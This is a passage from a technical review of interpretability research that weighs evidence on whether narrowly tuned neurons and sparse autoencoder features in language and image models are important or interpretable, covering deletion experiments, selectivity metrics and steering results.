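Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so deleting one unit left the model unable to handle the difficult sentences of one kind. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Deleting either unit did little harm when the verb was close to its subject.

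Lakretz and colleagues also explained how the units work. Each LSTM unit has gates that control when it stores new information, erases old information and outputs its value. The singular unit opens its input gate for a singular subject, keeps the gate mostly closed for later nouns, and outputs the stored value just before the verb. Its output weights have opposite effects on singular and plural verb forms.

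Other units also encode number, but less reliably. A linear classifier trained on all the units except these two could predict the subject's number for a few words, but failed once a second noun of the other number appeared, because those units had switched to encoding the new noun's number. This explains why the model could still handle the easy sentences after the deletion of any single unit.

Deleting unit 988 had no large effect on the sentences from real text, although the model needed it for difficult sentences with singular subjects. As with the bed unit in the image classifier, averaging over mixed cases hid the unit's role. Lakretz and colleagues found both units by deleting each unit in turn and only then examined their tuning, so the experiment shows that important units can be selective, but not how often selective units are important.

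### Ranking neurons for particular languages

Deleting neurons one at a time takes a lot of computation in large models, so researchers usually rank the neurons first and delete the highest-ranked ones. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) proposed two ranking methods for translation and language models. The first trains a classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from the neurons' activations, and ranks the neurons with the largest weights highest. The second uses no labels. It trains several models on different data and ranks each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model.

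Dalvi and colleagues checked both rankings by setting neurons to zero from the top or the bottom of each list, and report that the results supported them. The two methods picked out some of the same neurons, such as those that track a word's position in the sentence. Verbs and places depended on many more neurons than small closed classes such as determiners. The first ranking has the same weakness as the sentiment classifier, since its weights show which neurons are useful to a separate classifier.

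Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tried to rank neurons by how much the model uses them. They divided the model's output score backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons in proportion to their contributions, which gave each neuron one relevance value per text. For each language, they computed the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance values over many texts, normalised it within the layer, and kept the neurons above a threshold.

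They tested this on Llama-2-7B with English, Chinese and Vietnamese. For comparison, they deleted the same number of neurons chosen by the entropy of their activations across languages (the method described in the section on the index), and the same number chosen at random. The table gives the drop in accuracy on multiple-choice tests, in percentage points.

| Target language | Loss in that language, entropy | Loss in that language, random | Loss in that language, CRANE | Largest loss in another language, CRANE |
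|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 9.1 (Vietnamese) |
| Vietnamese | Gain of 1.1 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 10.6 (English) |
| Chinese | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 (Vietnamese) |

Neurons that were narrow by the entropy measure mattered less than randomly chosen ones in all three languages. This resembles the result for class-selective units in image classifiers. However, a multiple-choice test may be a poor way to measure their role, because a neuron could help a model write Vietnamese without helping it choose between four answers.

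CRANE found more important neurons for English and Vietnamese, but deleting the neurons it selected for Chinese damaged Chinese performance less than deleting random neurons. Le and Li nevertheless write that the method beat both baselines in all settings.

The neurons were also less specific to one language than the raw drops in score suggest. Each test has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The intact model scored 20.8 points above that in English and 12.2 in Vietnamese. Deleting the "English" neurons removed about half of this margin in English and about three quarters in Vietnamese.

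Kurtosis is a strange choice here because it would give a low score to a neuron that contributed equally to every Vietnamese text, even though the model would depend on that neuron constantly. It gives high scores to neurons that contribute a great deal to a few texts and little to most. The better results for English and Vietnamese may therefore come more from measuring relevance instead of activation than from using kurtosis.

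### Neurons for one sense of a word

"Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. A neuron that responds to both meanings looks polysemantic, which researchers would usually take as a sign of superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that the neuron may be responding to the word "bank" itself, whatever it means. They call this the lexical-identity confound.

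One study compared which neurons two sentences activate when they share either a word used with different meanings or a meaning expressed in different words. Across 407 words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more similar activity than a shared meaning. In Llama-2-70B, for example, the average similarity was 0.117 for sentences that shared a word and 0.076 for those that shared a meaning.

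The confound also affects sparse autoencoder features. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for these words responded about equally to both senses. One feature in GPT-2 did so for 232 words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs.

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons that do separate the senses. They divided the difference between a neuron's mean activations for the two senses by the spread of its activations, much as d-prime does, and called the neuron sense-selective if the result exceeded 2. Fewer than 1% of neurons met this threshold. Some may have met it by chance, because the study included words with as few as five sentences per sense. With only five, about 1.3% of neurons would meet it by chance if their activations were normally distributed and unrelated to the sense.

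The causal test replaced the sense-selective neurons' activations at the ambiguous word with their averages, in all layers at once. Two control groups of the same size consisted of random neurons and neurons insensitive to the word's sense. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing the sense-selective neurons' activations changed the next-token probabilities 3 to 5 times as much as replacing those of the controls. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

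The absolute changes were tiny, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001 to 0.001. This is unsurprising, since only about 50 of the 3,000 to 20,000 neurons in a layer were deleted, but it means that the models hardly depended on these neurons.

A second test in GPT-2 checked whether the damage was specific to one sense. The table gives the change in perplexity, averaged over 53 words.

| Neurons deleted | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
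|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Blind to the sense | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The pattern is as expected, but random deletion changed perplexity on the sense-A sentences more than targeted deletion did, and in the opposite direction. Only the sense-B effect is clearly larger than this noise.

The smaller ratio in larger models is consistent with *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023), which found that silencing a neuron selective for French did less harm in larger Pythia models. Redundant neurons in the larger models could explain both results.

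Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for neurons selective for the agent of a sentence (who did it) or the time (when it happened). They removed these neurons from four small models, then trained the models further to answer questions about sentences. Removing the agent neurons lowered the score on agent questions by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Removing the time neurons lowered the score on time questions in all four models, by 2.4 to 4.9 points.

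All the scores for time questions are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that there were only 41 such questions and that each loss amounts to one or two of them. The large gain for agents is harder to dismiss, and the harm from removing agent neurons also shrank as model size increased in GPT-2 and Pythia models, where Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test five times. They trained the models after deleting the neurons, so the experiment measures what a model can learn without them rather than what it was already using them for.

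### Neurons for kinds of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for specialised neurons in large models. The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

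To estimate a neuron's effect on a task, they multiplied the difference between its activations in the two versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer with respect to that activation. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. On average, two tasks shared 12.9% of these neurons if they came from the same domain and 3.0% if they came from different domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

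Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activations with values from the altered problem, and tested the model on another task.

| Domain of the deleted neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
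| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their means gave results similar to swapping in values from an altered problem, a method that could push a model towards the wrong answer instead of only removing information. Models without their language neurons made grammatical mistakes but still reasoned mostly correctly, while models without their physical-reasoning neurons wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions.

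So a very small group of neurons can matter a great deal for one kind of task and hardly at all for others. But Han and colleagues chose the neurons by their estimated effect, not by their tuning. A neuron could be active on almost every text and still belong to the language group if the grammatical tasks were the ones that depended on its exact value. Starting with narrowly tuned neurons might have led to a different group.

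### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues ran the same 10 million tokens through two independently trained models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. If two neurons were each other's best match, they counted both as "Rosetta neurons". This selection method resembles the second ranking of Dalvi and colleagues.

Larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. Between two copies of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) matched. Between two copies of the 410-million-parameter model, 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) matched. Across model families, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks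 had few matches and showed no such trend.

The Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the other neurons did not. This held for vocabulary kurtosis, as described in the section on training for selectivity, and for the kurtosis of the neurons' values before the activation function, both in Pythia and in OpenCLIP, a family of image models. Dravid and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each sampled OpenCLIP neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. As language models grew, more of the texts that most activated their Rosetta neurons came from code and mathematics.

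Dravid and colleagues explain the split as a problem of sharing limited space. Suppose a model represents more features than it has neurons, and rank the features by importance, so that the feature of rank r has importance proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Let s be a feature's isolation, meaning how strongly it dominates its best neuron compared with everything else that neuron carries. With N neurons, the model should

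maximize Σ importance × log(1 + s), while keeping Σ s below a constant × N

The logarithm makes the first gains in isolation worth more than later ones. At the optimum, a little more isolation has to be worth the same for every feature that receives any, so importance divided by (1 + s) must be constant. This gives

s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and s = 0 for the rest

The cutoff r₀ grows as N to the power 1/β, which is slower than N. If β is 2, a model with four times as many neurons isolates only twice as many features, but 1 + s becomes four times as large for each feature that the smaller model had already isolated. Features below the cutoff stay mixed. If a neuron in one model has a match in another only when one feature dominates it, then as models grow, the number of matched neurons rises slowly and those neurons become more selective.

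The observed powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. However, the argument assumes that training solves this problem, and Dravid and colleagues say that it still has to be derived from how models actually learn.

If the explanation is right, Rosetta neurons carry the most important features, so deleting them should damage the model more than deleting other neurons. Dravid and colleagues set 2,672 Rosetta neurons in Pythia-160M to zero, about 7% of its 36,864 MLP neurons. Perplexity rose sharply, and much more than when they deleted the same number of other neurons from the same layers, a control they repeated with five samples.

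This is good evidence that the recurring neurons matter, but weak evidence about selectivity. The neurons were chosen because they recur across models, and two models could easily share a neuron that is active on nearly every token. The control neurons were matched by layer but not by overall activity, which affects how much damage zero ablation does. Pythia-160M was also the smallest Pythia model in the main comparison, so its Rosetta neurons were among the least selective. Deleting the more and the less selective Rosetta neurons separately, with activity matched, would show whether selectivity makes a neuron more important.

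### A neuron that recognises JavaScript

One Rosetta neuron shows how reliable a single unit can be as a detector. Dravid and colleagues picked this neuron and one other from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, both with their strongest activations on JavaScript. They ranked a collection of functions in six programming languages by each neuron's average activation, then kept the top 16 million tokens of each ranking, which is how much JavaScript the collection contains.

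The Rosetta neuron's selection had an F1 score of 0.98, a measure that combines precision and recall. The other neuron's selection scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. GPT-2 learned JavaScript almost as well from the Rosetta neuron's selection as from the true JavaScript files, with perplexities of 3.02 and 3.01 on new code. The text that activated the other neuron most strongly had also looked like JavaScript, but the neuron responded to web programming more broadly.

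This score is far better than that of AlexNet's butterfly unit, which missed 95% of monarchs at the threshold that made it precise. Part of the difference comes from averaging over all the tokens in a function, which reduces the effect of errors on single tokens.

The experiment shows only that the neuron carries the information. Dravid and colleagues used the neuron to sort files and did not report how deleting it affects the JavaScript that Pythia generates. The neuron could be a perfect indicator that the rest of the model does not use.

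### Features selective for names

Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to be more selective than neurons, so they offer another test of whether selectivity predicts importance. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small while it did the name task described earlier, where it might have to continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the wrong one.

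The intact model scored the right name about 3.7 points above the wrong one. Removing one feature reduced this lead by 0.67 points on average when the feature's preferred name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Removing fifteen features together reduced the average lead only to 3.33 and left 98.4% of answers correct. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary.

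The second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten most selective features each prefer a different name. Deleting all ten removes little more than one relevant feature per sentence, so the test doesn't show that the model can do without fifteen features for "Mary". Later attention heads may also have compensated for some of the loss, as they do elsewhere in this task.

Munigety also compared ten features by selectivity, measured as a feature's activation when its name was the right answer divided by its activation when the name was the wrong one. The more selective features tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). The features for Sid and Eve had ratios of 322 and 165 but reduced the lead by only 0.34 and 0.30 points, while the feature for Jane had a ratio of 19 and reduced it by 1.16.

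With only ten features, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. The least selective feature, for Dan, also had a small effect. The ratio exaggerates differences in selectivity because it becomes enormous when the lower activation is close to zero. Ratios of 19 and 322 correspond to class selectivity indices of 0.90 and 0.99. The effects are also unstable, as Sid's is 0.34 here but 0.85 in another test in the same paper. The data are a reason not to assume that the most selective feature is the most important, but they don't establish the reverse.

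Rewording the sentences, for example to "it was John who handed a drink to", left the features strongly active but reduced the average effect of removing one from 0.89 to 0.42 points. For Sid, the effect fell almost to zero. A feature can therefore keep its tuning in a new context while the model relies on it much less.

### Entropy neurons

Other neurons matter even though they favour no particular word or topic. Stolfo and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which are in a model's last layer and adjust how confident its predictions are. These neurons have large output weights, but the unembedding matrix maps those weights to almost zero, so the neurons barely change tokens' scores relative to one another.

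Entropy neurons work through the final normalization step, which also causes some self-repair. When an entropy neuron makes the residual stream larger, this step shrinks the score of each token. If two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both scores lowers that probability to 73% but keeps the same token ahead. An experimenter who deleted the neuron but held the normalization fixed would see almost no effect, and one who measured only whether the top token was correct might see none.

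## Whether narrow tuning makes a unit interpretable

Researchers usually justify studying selective units with two inferences. They infer that they can understand a unit because it is narrowly tuned, and that understanding it lets them explain part of what the network does. Either inference can fail while the other holds, so each needs its own test.

### Narrow units without a meaning and broad units with one

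*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows a feature that is narrow but hard to describe. It comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of DINOv3, an image model. The average feature in that autoencoder is inactive for 96% of images. The images that activate this one most are a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. A statistic that depends only on how rarely a feature is active could give it as high a score as a feature that responds only to boats.

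Conversely, a unit whose activation equals the average brightness of the image would have almost no class selectivity, like a detector of vertical edges. But its activation for a new image would be easy to predict.

Some features in language models are interpretable even though they are active on many inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of these is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The frequent activity came from the model's activations rather than from a quirk of the autoencoder's training. When Sun and colleagues removed these features' directions from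 the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, it learned almost no frequently active features. This did not happen when they removed the same number of less frequently active features.

Some broad features seem to have no fixed meaning. One pair of features appeared to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified the members of such pairs and asked a language model which member's examples the output resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the language model judged 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

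### Measuring whether the activating inputs are alike

Narrow activity makes a unit understandable only if the inputs that activate it resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score to measure this resemblance. A separate pretrained network, the encoder, turns each test image into a vector, and the similarity s of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by the product of the two rescaled activations a:

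MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Suppose a unit has activations of 10 and 8 for two pictures of parrots, 2 for a phone and 0 for a ruler. Rescaling these activations gives 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The similarities in the table are invented.

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Parrot 1 and phone | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Parrot 2 and phone | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
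| Ruler and either parrot | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler and phone | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.16 | 0.756 |

The score is 0.756 divided by 1.16, or 0.65. If the second parrot and the phone swapped activations, the score would fall to 0.24, but kurtosis and every other measure of sparseness would stay the same. A unit that responded equally to every image would score 0.27, the unweighted average over the six pairs. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) calls this the uniform level and recommends reporting it with every score.

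The formula above comes from the released code. Pach and colleagues print a different formula, which divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. It would give the parrot unit only 0.13 and would lower the score of any unit that is inactive most of the time. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) also makes the weights sum to 1, in a version of the formula that can compare images with text.

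Pach and colleagues compared the score with people's judgements. In 1,000 questions, participants saw the 16 images that most activated each of two units and chose the more similar set. Their choices agreed with the score 79.0% of the time, rising from 55.7% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This validates the score as a measure of visible similarity, but participants did not have to name a concept or predict an activation. They also saw only the images with the strongest activations, which can misrepresent the rest, as they did for the butterfly unit.

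The best neurons in CLIP scored only 0.01, while the best sparse autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. A perfect score can mean little, because a feature that was active for just two nearly identical pictures would get one. The score also depends on the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between two images is 0.07 in DINOv3 but 0.52 in CLIP, so a unit with no preference would score much higher with CLIP's vectors. The brightness unit would probably score low with either encoder, because bright pictures need not have anything else in common.

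### Coherence without an encoder

Filus and Pokuciński's own measure, latent activation coherence, compares images by which of the autoencoder's features they activate. A feature counts as active for an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training images. The similarity of two images is the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. If one bird picture activates features for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates features for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, their similarity is 3/5. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

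Across features, the rank correlation between coherence and the MonoSemanticity score ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 in autoencoders trained on DINOv3, 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. The two measures differed on the feature that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food, which had a MonoSemanticity score of about 0.3, well above the level for random pairs, but a coherence of only 0.05. Coherence can also be misleading, because a feature for the color red could score low if red things appear in many settings that each activate different features.

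To test whether coherence matters in practice, Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear classifier on each autoencoder's features to recognise 100 classes of image. They then set the features with the largest weights for a class to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on that class. When they zeroed one feature, the correlation between the accuracy loss and average coherence was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2.

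These correlations compare the averages of 18 autoencoders, so they do not show that the more coherent features within an autoencoder matter more. They may also reflect the number of active features. Autoencoders that allowed only ten active features per image tended to have higher coherence, and a classifier with only ten active features will depend more on each. The experiment measured damage to the added classifier, so it does not show that the original image model used the features.

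### Separating the distributions of activations

If labels are available, one can compare a unit's activations for different concepts directly. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, estimate the distribution of activations for each of k concepts and compute a distance between them, where H is entropy:

D = √([H(all concepts mixed equally) − average H(one concept)] / log₂ k)

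D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The quantity in square brackets is the mutual information between activation and concept when the concepts are equally common, so D also gives high scores to units that respond to every class at a different level. The formula alone would give a perfect detector of one class in ten only 0.38. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this by assigning 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept, but a detector with a single activation from another concept might not qualify.

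On five sets of labelled text, neurons in Gemma-2-2B had average distances (D) of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.45 to 0.71 for the features of a large sparse autoencoder. Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to erase single concepts, and subtracted the average accuracy lost on other concepts from the accuracy lost on the target. This difference correlated with D at 0.77 when they partially suppressed activations and at 0.66 when they set whole units to zero. The data combine results from ordinary models and autoencoders, so other differences between the two could contribute to these correlations.

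### Hypotheses that can fail

A unit can pass all these tests and still explain nothing about the network. In "Towards falsifiable interpretability research", Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers rarely state what result would prove their interpretation of a unit wrong. They also borrow an example to show that even a picture of what a unit prefers can mislead. The neuron in the example responds to random static, but an algorithm that searches for its ideal input might produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most.

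They show how to make a vague idea about selective neurons testable in four stages.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | They could exist without being important |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, deleting selective neurons should lower accuracy | It does not distinguish single neurons from combinations |
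| Strong | Deleting curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, unless the network relies more on combinations of neurons that represent curves | |

Under the strong hypothesis, if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, deleting a direction that represents curves should do more harm than deleting single neurons. But every neuron is also a direction, so a search over all directions will find one at least as selective as the best neuron. If selectivity matters at all, the direction has an advantage from the start. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to choose the direction and the neurons on one set of images, compare the damage on another, and remove the same amount of activity in each case.

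Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers, who should study properties spread across neurons instead. Their main evidence is that networks can learn to do without much of their selectivity. But a network that learned its task without selective units may solve it differently, so its success does not show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units.

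Zhou and colleagues objected in 2018 to the suggestion that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They argued that this suggestion came from measuring overall accuracy, and that a selective unit can explain particular decisions, such as how the network recognises bedrooms. They also made a testable prediction, using a unit's tuning to predict which class would suffer most from its removal. These predictions were far more accurate than chance, but wrong for most units. Ait Hou and Hwa report similar specificity in GPT-2. In one layer, deleting neurons selective for one sense of "light" had effects 12 times more specific than deleting neurons insensitive to the sense, although the effects were tiny in absolute terms.

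Both sides can be right, because a selective unit can help explain why a network recognises a bedroom without explaining the network's overall accuracy.

### What superposition predicts about deletion

The theoretical argument for studying directions is superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a single unit can contribute to several meaningful directions, so deleting it removes parts of several features, perhaps without removing any of them completely.

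Suppose, for example, that two units represent three equally important features as directions 120 degrees apart, and the network reads each feature by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction. When a feature is active, its signal is 1.

| Feature | Value on unit 1 | Value on unit 2 | Signal left without unit 1 | Signal left without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
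| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Deleting either unit removes 1.5 of the total signal of 3. But deleting unit 1 removes all of feature A and leaves most of B and C, while deleting unit 2 damages B and C equally and leaves A intact. The unit aligned with one feature is no more important overall, but losing it does much more damage to that feature. Selectivity in the image classifiers was likewise a poor predictor of overall damage but a better predictor of damage to single classes.

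If the most important features get their own units, as Dravid and colleagues propose and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also suggests, selective units should instead be more important than average. That prediction fits the neurons that recur across language models, but not the class-selective units in DeepMind's experiments. Superposition is therefore compatible with either result, depending on which features get their own units, so the deletion results are weak evidence for or against it. Redundant units and the choice of value that replaces a deleted unit's activation can also explain much of the pattern.

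Superposition does not settle whether directions or single neurons are the better object of study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends single neurons as a basis for tracing how a model performs a task. A task could depend on only a few neurons even if each of them also takes part in many other tasks.

### Whether sparse autoencoder features avoid the problem

Sparse autoencoders could solve the problem of mixed units, but what activates a feature can still differ from what the feature does. A feature's effects can also vary across contexts, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out and as happened with GPT-2's features for names.

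*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which influence the tokens it produces. One input feature reliably responds to tokens like "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". The description of what activates the feature is correct but does not predict this effect.

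Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) compared 90 autoencoders on three language models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a description, and usefulness by how well amplifying features steered the output. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering. The relationship disappeared when the researchers selected the features with the largest effects on the model's confidence.

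A feature's label can also fail to predict what amplifying the feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) labelled a feature in Qwen3-1.7B "AI self-disclaimer" from the texts that activated it most. The model normally included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero, and at half that strength the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead.

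The same model had three features that could apparently substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three turned some of these texts into placeholders, in 7 of 72 outputs. This happened in only 6 of 2,400 outputs when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount, so the effect depended on the direction of the change as well as its size. Because the distortion was large, the result may be poor evidence of how the features work together in ordinary use.

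Comparisons with random features raise a more basic doubt about whether autoencoders find the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which part of each feature stayed at, or close to, its random starting value. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted editing of the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variance.

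The results are similar when the network is random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders trained on randomly initialized language models often had interpretability scores close to those for trained models. Benson and colleagues found the same tendency in the MonoSemanticity score, using models that summarise satellite images. In one of these models, features with random output directions had 83% to 87% of the trained features' advantage over the uniform level. Any direction, even a random one, is most active for inputs that lie close together in the model's activations, and these inputs often resemble one another, which probably explains much of the score.

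In the satellite study, trained autoencoders left one-eighth as much variance unexplained as those with random directions, so random baselines do not show that trained features are useless. There is also direct evidence that some features affect behaviour as their labels suggest. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and raised one feature at a time while asking for a one-word description of a blank white picture. Across 1,000 features, the similarity between the answer and the images that most activated the feature rose from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, correct class names scored 0.28 and random ones 0.19. This shows that raising a feature is often enough to change the answer in the expected direction, but not that the model needs the feature.

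### What to report about a selective unit

The table lists what researchers would need to report to support a claim that a unit detects parrots and that the network uses it to recognise them.

| Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many units they examined and how they chose this one | The best of thousands can look selective by chance |
| Its selectivity, how often it is active, and the scores expected by chance | Scores depend on the number of classes and on the encoder |
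| Examples from its whole range of activation | The strongest activations can misrepresent the others |
| How well people can predict its activation on new images from the description | Similar images may still have no describable feature in common |
| The same scores for random directions and an untrained network | Sparsity alone can produce high scores |
| The effect of deleting it on parrots and on everything else, with the replacement value | Averages can hide the damage, and the replacement value can add to it |
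| The effect of deleting other units from the same layer with similar activity | Deleting any highly active unit may do harm |
| The effect of deleting it together with other parrot units | Backups can hide its role |
| The effect of activating it where there is no parrot, in several contexts | A unit may respond to parrots without making the network report one |

The first five rows are enough to support a claim about what the unit responds to. Researchers also need the three deletion tests to claim that the network relies on the unit, and the last row matters if they claim that the unit can make the network detect a parrot.
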